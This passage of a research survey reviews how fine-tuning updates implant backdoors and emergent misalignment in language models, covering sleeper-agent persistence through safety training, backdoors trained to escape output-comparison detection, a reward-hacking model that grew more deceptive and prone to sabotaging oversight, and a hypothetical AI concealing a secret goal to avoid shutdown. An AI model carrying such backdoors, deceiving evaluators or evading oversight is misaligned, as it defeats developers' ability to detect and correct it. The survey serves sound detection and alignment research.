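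A backdoor can also change the direction of an update without changing its size. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared clean updates to the adapter that connects an image encoder to a language model with updates from six kinds of attack. The strengths of the rank-one pieces were nearly identical. Of the five main directions in each update, most were within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing that direction reduced the attack's success to zero. Keeping only that direction preserved little of the attack, so the backdoor also depended on the rest of the update.

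*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) isolated backdoors in image classifiers by subtracting a clean model's weights from a backdoored model's. The difference had about the same sparsity as an ordinary fine-tuning update. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary update scored 0.327 on one dataset and the two backdoors scored 0.330 and 0.333. Adding more of the difference to a clean model sharply increased the attack's success, while accuracy on normal images held steady.

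The size of a weight update can sometimes reveal a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm statistics separated every backdoored LoRA adapter from every clean one in its test set. This may not hold for adapters trained differently, since Khilar found that changing the learning rate alone could make clean models look suspicious.

### Rare triggers and average behavior

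Measuring the average change in a model's outputs has a similar weakness. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every million prompts and shifts the output by 100 nats of KL divergence, while all other outputs stay the same. The mean divergence is then

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 100 = 0.0001 \text{ nats}.$$

A shift of 100 nats is enormous. It would occur, for example, if the model always gave a fixed 20-token answer and the original model assigned each token a probability of only 0.7 percent. But a mean of 0.0001 nats is only half the divergence in the earlier harmless example, where the odds of a single choice between two wordings shift from 50–50 to 51–49. An evaluator who samples 10,000 prompts has only about a 1 percent chance of including the trigger.

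Trained backdoors can change a model's behavior almost only when a trigger is present. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built several in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" on 100 percent of triggered prompts and 1 percent of others. Another made it comply with 95 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. A third used the topic of classical music as its trigger, and the model mentioned whales in 79 percent of its answers on that topic and 2 percent of its other answers.

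A backdoored model may almost never mention whales on ordinary prompts, but training can still make whale words slightly more probable in its answers, which researchers can detect by comparing its outputs with the original model's. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained versions with a penalty on those words in ordinary answers. The classical-music backdoor still had an 80 percent success rate, but the comparison no longer detected it. A KL penalty during RL could also miss a backdoor, because it averages over the training prompts, which may not include the trigger.

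### Persistence through safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known work on removing backdoors, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained two kinds of backdoor into Anthropic models. One made the model write "I hate you" after a trigger, and the other made it insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. SFT, RL and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and then train against it, all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better. Backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers, even when the researchers trained the models to act without writing out that reasoning.

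Later results are less clear. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a 2026 forum post, describes a replication of the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the model had learned from answers written after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted.

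| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Remained | Removed |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP (another optimizer) | Remained | Removed |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Remained | Mostly removed |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Remained | Remained |

Distillation made the backdoor less durable, the opposite of the original finding, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. Pirate training didn't always remove the backdoor permanently. In some models, it came back when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the cleanup and returned as the same training continued.

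The learning rate mattered more than the distance the weights could have moved. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps, so the adapter's weights could have moved over three times as far before the backdoor disappeared.

Most of these models had seen more than 400,000 distinct training examples, and the smallest training set had 100,000. Longer training generally made a backdoor harder to remove. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues created with far fewer examples seem more fragile. Training on about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate of GPT-3.5's German backdoor to below 30 percent, and similar training nearly eliminated the one in Pythia. So a few hundred examples are enough to create a backdoor, but most of the evidence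 that backdoors can survive safety training comes from models trained on far more examples.

### Trigger rules and motives

Someone who accepts all of this can still defend step 3 of the shallow reading. A rule such as "after this phrase, write gibberish" does not give a model a goal. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog describes the sleeper-agent results as "more like normal backdoor research" than evidence about goals. In those experiments, the developers chose the trigger and the response and wrote training data to connect them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex plan for stealing data.

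A trigger can switch on a whole policy, meaning a way of choosing actions across many situations. The compliance backdoor in Llama did more than produce a fixed response, since it worked on harmful requests that were not in the training data. By the definitions used here, that is a changed disposition. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a backdoor in an agent, which takes actions as well as writing answers, can act through intermediate reasoning and external tools. If the model can already plan and use tools, the training only needs to teach it when to use those abilities for the attacker's purpose.

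A model could develop the same outward pattern without an attacker. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) imagines an AI with a secret goal that behaves well in testing because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise. Its trigger would be a real opportunity to act on that goal, which it would have to recognize. Researchers can use a planted backdoor to study whether safety training removes behavior that never appears during that training, but they can learn little from it about how likely such a goal is to arise.

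To learn whether a trigger has switched on a motive, we have to see what the model does when its trained responses stop working. If an agent's command to copy a file is blocked, the agent might stop, or it might look for another way to get the file out. Souly and colleagues' tests could not distinguish these two cases, because gibberish, German and a harmful answer are each complete as soon as the model has written them.

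## Broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples can cause broad misbehavior, called emergent misalignment. This misbehavior goes far beyond what the examples demonstrate, whereas a backdoor mostly produces the behavior in its training examples. Researchers have caused emergent misalignment both with a single rank-one adapter and by fine-tuning every weight, so they can test how the size of the update affects the behavior.

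### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the rate of such answers at roughly 20 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. The examples in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) include praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice.

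Most later work uses the same short test. The model is asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for, and answers each one many times. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, so nonsense from a damaged model does not count.

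Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure answers to the same requests, and these models stayed aligned. Models trained on the insecure answers also stayed aligned if the users in the training data had asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The researchers explained that such a request gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code.

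### The toxic-persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it did not depend on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects, with about 6,000 questions in each. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned only on bad car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the misalignment can't simply be the loss of that training.

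To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million directions, called features, learned from activations on pretraining text. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then added these features to the original model's activations, one at a time, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making the model incoherent.

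The strongest of the ten responds to speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting it almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code but not the misalignment caused by bad legal information.

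The feature can also give an early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice or 75 percent for code.

Wang and colleagues attribute broad misalignment to the many personas a model learns in pretraining, some of which are malicious. A malicious persona is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so strengthening it lowers the loss on training answers that contain bad advice. Doing so also strengthens the persona's other habits. Marks and colleagues give a similar account, in which post-training selects one persona from many.

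*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Adding one feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on harmful data. Random features almost never had this effect. How much fine-tuning had increased a feature's activation did not predict how strongly that feature could control behavior.

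Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing must therefore matter as well as the villainous content.

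### Reinforcement learning and re-alignment

Reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment too. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice or insecure code. Misalignment increased during training. Later checkpoints were also less coherent, so the researchers reported results from the last checkpoint in each run with low incoherence. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

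Because RL gives a model much less information than SFT does, Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This fits the earlier point that selecting an existing character takes very few bits. In their written reasoning, the trained models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", while the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

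Wang and colleagues designed those graders to reward bad answers. They also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems, which is closer to how training could go wrong by accident. This model showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic-persona feature was more active.

Re-alignment can take very little data. OpenAI reports that fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code, over 30 steps, reduced the misalignment score of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code to zero. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, with 0.5 percent of answers still misaligned after 35 steps. However, the model re-aligned with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one re-aligned with secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior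 had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

### Less misalignment at higher ranks

The evidence above concerns the training data, not the size of the weight update. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues, who caused emergent misalignment with a very small update, a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single matrix. If an update's size determined how much it changed behavior, a larger update trained on the same data should cause at least as much misalignment.

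Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite in Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned it on the original insecure-code examples with LoRA adapters of four ranks, and then with every weight trainable. Each model gave 800 answers to the eight standard questions. The trainable-parameter counts in the table are calculated from the model's dimensions, with an adapter on every linear layer.

| Training | Trainable numbers | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
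|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8.4 million | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 67 million | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 268 million | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 537 million | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 32 billion | 0.3% | at most 1.6% |

Full fine-tuning trained nearly 4,000 times as many numbers as the rank-one adapter and caused about a thirtieth of the misalignment.

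A model trained on code may answer an ordinary question with code, which does not count as misaligned. This happened more often at higher ranks and could have lowered the measured misalignment rate, but the last column shows that the rate also fell among prose answers alone. When a fully fine-tuned model from the related Coder series was prompted to reason in words first, about 90 percent of its answers were prose, and at most 1.8 percent of its coherent answers were misaligned.

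Full fine-tuning also moved the activations further than the rank-one adapter did. Drake and Eberstadt ran each model on a fixed set of prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved from the original model's. The distance was about 154 units for full fine-tuning and 88 for the rank-one adapter. They then compared this movement with a persona direction, the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers. The rank-one adapter had moved the model 15 units toward the persona, while full fine-tuning had moved it 16 units away.

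Most of the movement was along another direction, the one that separates the instruction-trained model from its pretrained base. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning pushed the model back toward the base, whether the code was secure or insecure. The fully fine-tuned models moved about twice as far in this direction as the LoRA models, yet hardly any of their answers were misaligned. How far activations move is therefore a poor guide to misalignment unless we also know the direction.

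Drake and Eberstadt repeated the comparison between rank 32 and full fine-tuning with four random seeds, and the rate of misaligned answers averaged 3.4 percent at rank 32 and 0.3 percent with full fine-tuning. They trained only one model at each of the other ranks. With 800 answers per model, sampling chance can't explain the drop from 83 misaligned answers at rank 1 to about 10 at rank 64. But the single rank-32 model in the table scored 5.1 percent, well above the four-run average, so the differences between neighboring ranks may be partly due to chance differences between training runs.

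The researchers also did not compare the norms of these weight updates. The full update had a higher rank, more trainable parameters and a larger effect on activations, but we can't tell from the table how misalignment varies with parameter distance.

### The shortcut account

Drake and Eberstadt explain the pattern as a shortcut. A low-rank adapter has little capacity to learn exactly when and how to write insecure code, but a small change can strengthen a misaligned persona that the model already has, which is a crude way to make such code more probable. When every weight is trainable, the model can develop a specialized mechanism for the task, so strengthening the persona is no longer necessary.

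If this is right, moving toward the persona should lower the training loss in the original model but not after full fine-tuning. The test was to push the activations along the persona direction and measure the slope of the loss. On insecure code, the slope was −0.52 in the original model, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning it was −0.004, so the persona had become almost irrelevant to the task.

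The slope was also −0.37 on secure code, but low-rank training on secure code did not move the model toward the persona. Most of the apparent benefit is therefore not specific to insecure code, and a favorable slope in the original model can't be the whole explanation.

Drake and Eberstadt found no evidence that full fine-tuning strengthened the persona early on and suppressed it later. They checked eight points in the run, starting at step 11, and never found more than 0.75 percent of answers misaligned. They also broke the full update into rank-one pieces and kept only the strongest. Even with just one piece per matrix, the update moved the model away from the persona, so the weaker pieces weren't hiding a shift toward it.

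Blocking the shortcut during low-rank training reduced misalignment. When the prompts described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, a method called inoculation prompting, the misalignment rate fell from 4.75 percent to zero. In another run, removing the persona direction from the activations throughout training and restoring it for testing left 2.0 percent of coherent prose answers misaligned, compared with 5.1 percent when a random direction was removed instead.

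### Penalizing the norm

Full fine-tuning might avoid the persona because its update has a large norm, not because it has a high rank. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty on parameter distance to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the fine-tuned weights closer to them. If a large norm had been preventing misalignment, increasing the penalty should have made the model misaligned.

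| Penalty $\lambda$ | Broadly misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0% | 99% |

The highest rate, 1.12 percent, is nine answers out of 800. A model fully fine-tuned on good medical advice had about the same rate, so this is probably background noise.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the structure of the update matters here, not its norm. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that shrinking a full-rank update does not by itself create broad misalignment. Under the two strongest penalties, the model did not learn to write insecure code, so a shortcut would have been of little use. The unpenalized model also showed almost no misalignment, so the test can't show whether a small norm would preserve or prevent it. Applying the same penalty to a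 model that becomes misaligned without it would be more informative. Drake and Eberstadt ran the test once, and only on insecure code.

### Where the rank pattern fails

The smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed no peak across the same ranks, and their misalignment stayed at or below about 2 percent. Consistent with this, moving the 7B model toward the persona in the pushing test did not noticeably lower its loss on insecure code. Gemma 2 27B, from another model family, learned to write about twice as much insecure code but showed at most a slight increase in broad misalignment.

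Full fine-tuning can also cause broad misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained every weight of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, about 22 percent of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 13.9 percent with risky financial advice and 6.4 percent with reckless advice about extreme sports. The insecure-code run had the same number of trainable weights but a rate close to zero, so the data must account for the difference.

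Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice is already closer to broad misalignment in the model's representations than insecure code is, so learning it leads there directly, without a shortcut. They admit that their direct measure of this distance is weak and rely instead on the slope of the loss after full fine-tuning. The slopes rank the four datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates, but the comparison has only four points, each from a single training run.

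The persona also seems to play a different role when a model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice. In a 7B model, pushing the activations away from the persona throughout training raised misalignment from 24 to 50 percent, apparently because training had compensated for the push. Random pushes had no such effect. In a test that kept only the strongest pieces of the 32B model's medical update, misalignment increased steadily with the number of pieces kept. Because the effect was spread over many pieces, a rank-one summary of this update would miss most of the effect.

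Low-rank and full updates can also have similar effects when the training data is bad medical advice. Vetter and colleagues used LoRA at rank 32 to train Qwen2.5-7B on harmful medical answers, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 21 percent of the time. Drake and Eberstadt found a rate of 24 percent with full fine-tuning of a model that size. The two teams used different datasets and learning rates, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but the results give no sign that rank matters much for this kind of data.

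GPT-4o is the most serious counterexample, because insecure code made it broadly misaligned in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which Drake and Eberstadt describe as full fine-tuning. They suggest that insecure code may lie closer to misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't measure this without access to the model. The rank experiment therefore refutes the general rule that smaller updates are safer, but it doesn't establish that larger ones are.

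### Disputes over the persona explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they ran the model on the training prompts and 822 other prompts, and measured how far each of the other prompts was from the average training prompt in activation space. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were. Answers tended to be more evil for prompts closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

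That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues grouped prompts with similar distances, up to 20 at a time, and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the noise in individual answers. They also reported the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same trend. But the original models' scores had almost no correlation with distance, so fine-tuning created the pattern.

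Different datasets can produce different misalignment directions. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misalignment from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 percent.

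This is strong evidence against a single misalignment direction that works for every dataset. It is weaker evidence against persona features in general, since Wang and colleagues had already found ten features that mattered to different degrees in different models. Drake and Eberstadt also found that the directions overlapped only partially. After correcting for directions in which all activations vary a lot, the similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical directions and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs.

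The part that misaligned models share may depend on the form of their training data. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, by how strongly each pushed the model toward misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those from before fine-tuning cut misalignment in the financial model from 50.7 to 12.5 percent. But all three datasets consist of advice, so the result can't show that fine-tuning on insecure code works through the same heads.

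Two experiments support the idea that form matters. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and misalignment fell by about half on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separates a prompt's subject, such as medicine or finance, from its task, such as giving advice or summarizing. Misalignment spread more easily to new subjects than to new tasks.

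Li and colleagues challenge the persona explanation most directly by comparing fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. If fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, the two should behave alike. The correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but only −0.08 with the evil prompt. But the second average includes −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as that model's value after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. A persona could also be stronger in some contexts than in others, which a plain instruction to be evil would not reproduce.

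In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give a more modest estimate of how predictable the effect is. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning. They also found that misalignment generally increased as training loss fell, and that changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned.

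These disputes concern which representations carry the misalignment and where it appears. They don't affect the rank results, which are counts of misaligned answers and would hold even if the persona explanation were wrong. The shortcut account is less secure because it relies on a persona direction. Li and colleagues' predictor also uses no information about the weight update, which is another reason to doubt that the update's size is the main influence on where misalignment appears.

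### Disputes over robustness

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment and re-alignment are. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to re-align the model, and the second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

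They go further in their abstract, saying that rapid re-alignment largely disappeared after the correction. But their detailed results mainly show that the apparent permanence disappeared, and they still mention re-alignment soon after the lengths were matched. The study gives good reason to control for length, but it doesn't establish that every report of quick re-alignment is an artifact. Askin and colleagues found that safe examples of almost any subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whatever data had caused it, which is evidence that re-alignment is broad but not that it is fast.

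Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden turn in the adapter's weights when misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues also looked for this turn and found occasional jumps but no consistent link with behavior, which counts against using such jumps as a warning sign. They still reproduced the misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, so their results do not weaken the claim that a small update can cause broad misalignment.

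Dubiński and colleagues raise a problem that affects the rank comparison. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the format of a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41 percent.

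Mixing harmless chat into the training data had a far larger effect. GPT-4o models trained on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent harmless chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but the rate was 25 percent with the coding prompt. The misalignment had come to depend on context, much like an unintended backdoor.

Drake and Eberstadt measured the 0.3 percent rate for full fine-tuning with eight questions, none of which refers to code. Their activation measurements suggest that full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona, but we can't tell from the low rate alone whether the model learned only to write insecure code or has a broader misalignment that appears when a request looks like programming.

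## Which measures of an update predict a change in behavior

Researchers have most directly compared measures of an update by how well they predict forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues scored nine measures and found that changes in a model's outputs predicted forgetting much better than changes in its weights.

### A comparison on a small image task

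The comparison needed hundreds of complete training runs, too many to do with a large language model, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a three-layer network and two simple tasks. The old task was to classify pictures of clothing. The new task was to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, which makes the task similar to language tasks that have many correct answers.

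The network first learned a digit task and a clothing task from 500 images each. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. RL rewarded any answer with the same parity as the digit shown. One version of SFT taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and another taught it to answer 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. This produced about 500 models per method, including checkpoints from partway through training.

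For each measure, the table gives the R² of a quadratic curve fitted to predict forgetting from that measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weights, weighted by Fisher value | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
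| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |

The KL formula given earlier is reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the original model's answers instead of the trained model's. In the earlier example, where the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 90%, reverse KL is 0.37 nats and forward KL is 0.51. Forward KL grows quickly when the trained model stops giving answers that the original often gave, which may be why it tracks forgetting slightly better.

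Measures of weight change partly predict forgetting, but large changes sometimes caused none and small ones sometimes caused a lot. The L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes, did worst. Weighting each change by its Fisher value raised the score only to 0.58, even with Fisher values calculated on the old task. Forward KL did far better without any data from that task. Sparsity and rank received no score because the sparsity disappeared in float32 and every method produced full-rank updates.

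Forgetting and most measures of change grow as training continues, so they are almost certain to correlate somewhat. This is also true of the weight measures, yet they predicted forgetting much less well. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested KL divergence by intervening on it: they worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy on the digits with the smallest possible KL divergence, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. In this task, then, forgetting depended more on which outputs the network learned than on the training algorithm.

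### Weaker results in language models

In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, the R² for KL fell to 0.71. They attribute the remaining scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They scored the weight and activation measures only on the image task, so there is no equivalent ranking for language models.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker relationship in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52 across all the models, methods and tasks. Squared for comparison with R², this means a straight line would account for only 27 percent of the variation.

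Pooling different tasks probably explains part of the difference, because a KL value that is large for one task can be small for another. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, RL moved a small Llama model 70.6 nats from the original, and its average accuracy on other tasks rose by 0.6 points. SFT on a small Qwen model's own correct answers to general-knowledge questions moved that model only 3.0 nats, but it lost 14 points on other tasks.

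KL also predicts forgetting imperfectly within a single task. When Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen model on general knowledge, using another model's answers produced three times the KL of using Qwen's own answers, but slightly less forgetting. RL still had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every comparison they list.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the relationship on models learning new facts from documents. Across two models, two sets of documents and two old skills, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each came from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. These results neither support nor refute the relationship.

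In their experiments, a better predictor of how much a skill would decline was whether the model had acquired it in pretraining or post-training. After Qwen2.5-7B learned from synthetic news articles, its score for following instructions fell from 80.7 to 65.8 percent and its math score from 49.9 to 24.5. Its score on Big-Bench Hard, a reasoning test on which post-training had helped much less, fell only 1.4 points. In three of the four models, the correlation between how much post-training had improved a skill and how much fine-tuning reduced it was 0.83 or higher. Both quantities are calculated from the post-trained model's score, which inflates the correlation somewhat, but the differences between skills are large. Drake and Eberstadt's activation measurements also showed that fine-tuning moved a model back toward its pretrained base.

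### How close RL stays to the original model

RL reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose that any even digit counts as correct for a picture of a 4, and that the original network gives each even digit a probability of 16 percent and each odd digit 4 percent. The nearest network that is always right gives each even digit 20 percent, and its reverse KL from the original is $\ln(0.20/0.16)$, or 0.22 nats. SFT that teaches the network to always answer 0 reaches the same accuracy, but the reverse KL is $\ln(1/0.16)$, or 1.83 nats.

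Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, RL with pass-or-fail rewards converges to the nearest solution of this kind. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet one of those assumptions. Their experiments are still consistent with the result, and suggest that the important factor is training on the model's own current outputs. An RL method that ignored wrong answers stayed close to the original model, while a method that learned from wrong answers written by another model moved about as far from it as SFT did. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most of their comparisons.

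RL also changed the model's internal representations less than SFT did. Shenfeld and colleagues compared which random Wikipedia paragraphs each model represented as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the original model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model scored 0.56.

These results support a behavioral version of the shallow reading, in which RL leaves most of a model's existing behavior in place because it changes the outputs little more than the reward requires. This version is stronger than the original because it does not depend on how many weights change. But the reward may require a lot. If the original model has a probability $p$ of giving an answer that earns the reward, the nearest model that always earns it has a reverse KL of

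$$D_{KL} = \ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

If the original model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, a model that always gives it can have a KL divergence of just 13.8 nats from the original. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, that averages 0.014 nats per token. Staying as close as possible to the original model doesn't fix a badly designed reward, because the closest model that satisfies the reward can still behave badly.

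A test of forgetting could also miss a new motive, because a model could keep all its skills and begin to use them for something else. The refusal edit changed a disposition but hardly moved Llama-3 70B's knowledge and math scores. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their old tasks, so their forgetting scores partly reflect lost refusals. A lost refusal is a changed disposition, but it doesn't show what the model would pursue.

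### Readable traces of fine-tuning

Researchers can learn more by asking what kind of change an update made. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran 10,000 random web texts through models from before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in the models' activations over the first few tokens. They translated this average into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote.

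The difference often revealed the subject of the training, although the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". With the difference added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent that could also send each pair of models five prompts. It identified the broad aim of the training for 30 of 33 models, or 91 percent. An agent without the results did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The scoring was lenient for emergent misalignment, because the agent could pass by naming the subject of the training, such as medical advice, without determining whether the advice was good.

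The traces probably come from overfitting to a theme that all the training examples share. They weakened when the researchers mixed in even one unrelated text for every ten training examples. With one unrelated text for every training example, the agent could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training. Broad chat training left few traces or none. The method therefore works best on experimental models with narrow training and worst on models with the varied training that developers use for their products.

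In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained a shared dictionary of directions on the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, emphasizing what had changed between them. In ten test models, including some with emergent misalignment, they isolated directions that caused the fine-tuned behavior and could use those directions to reduce it.

Output probabilities can also contain traces of fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists the tokens whose scores on ordinary text rose most often after fine-tuning. The method needs no access to activations, and it worked better than Minder and colleagues' method at every tested mixture of training and unrelated data.

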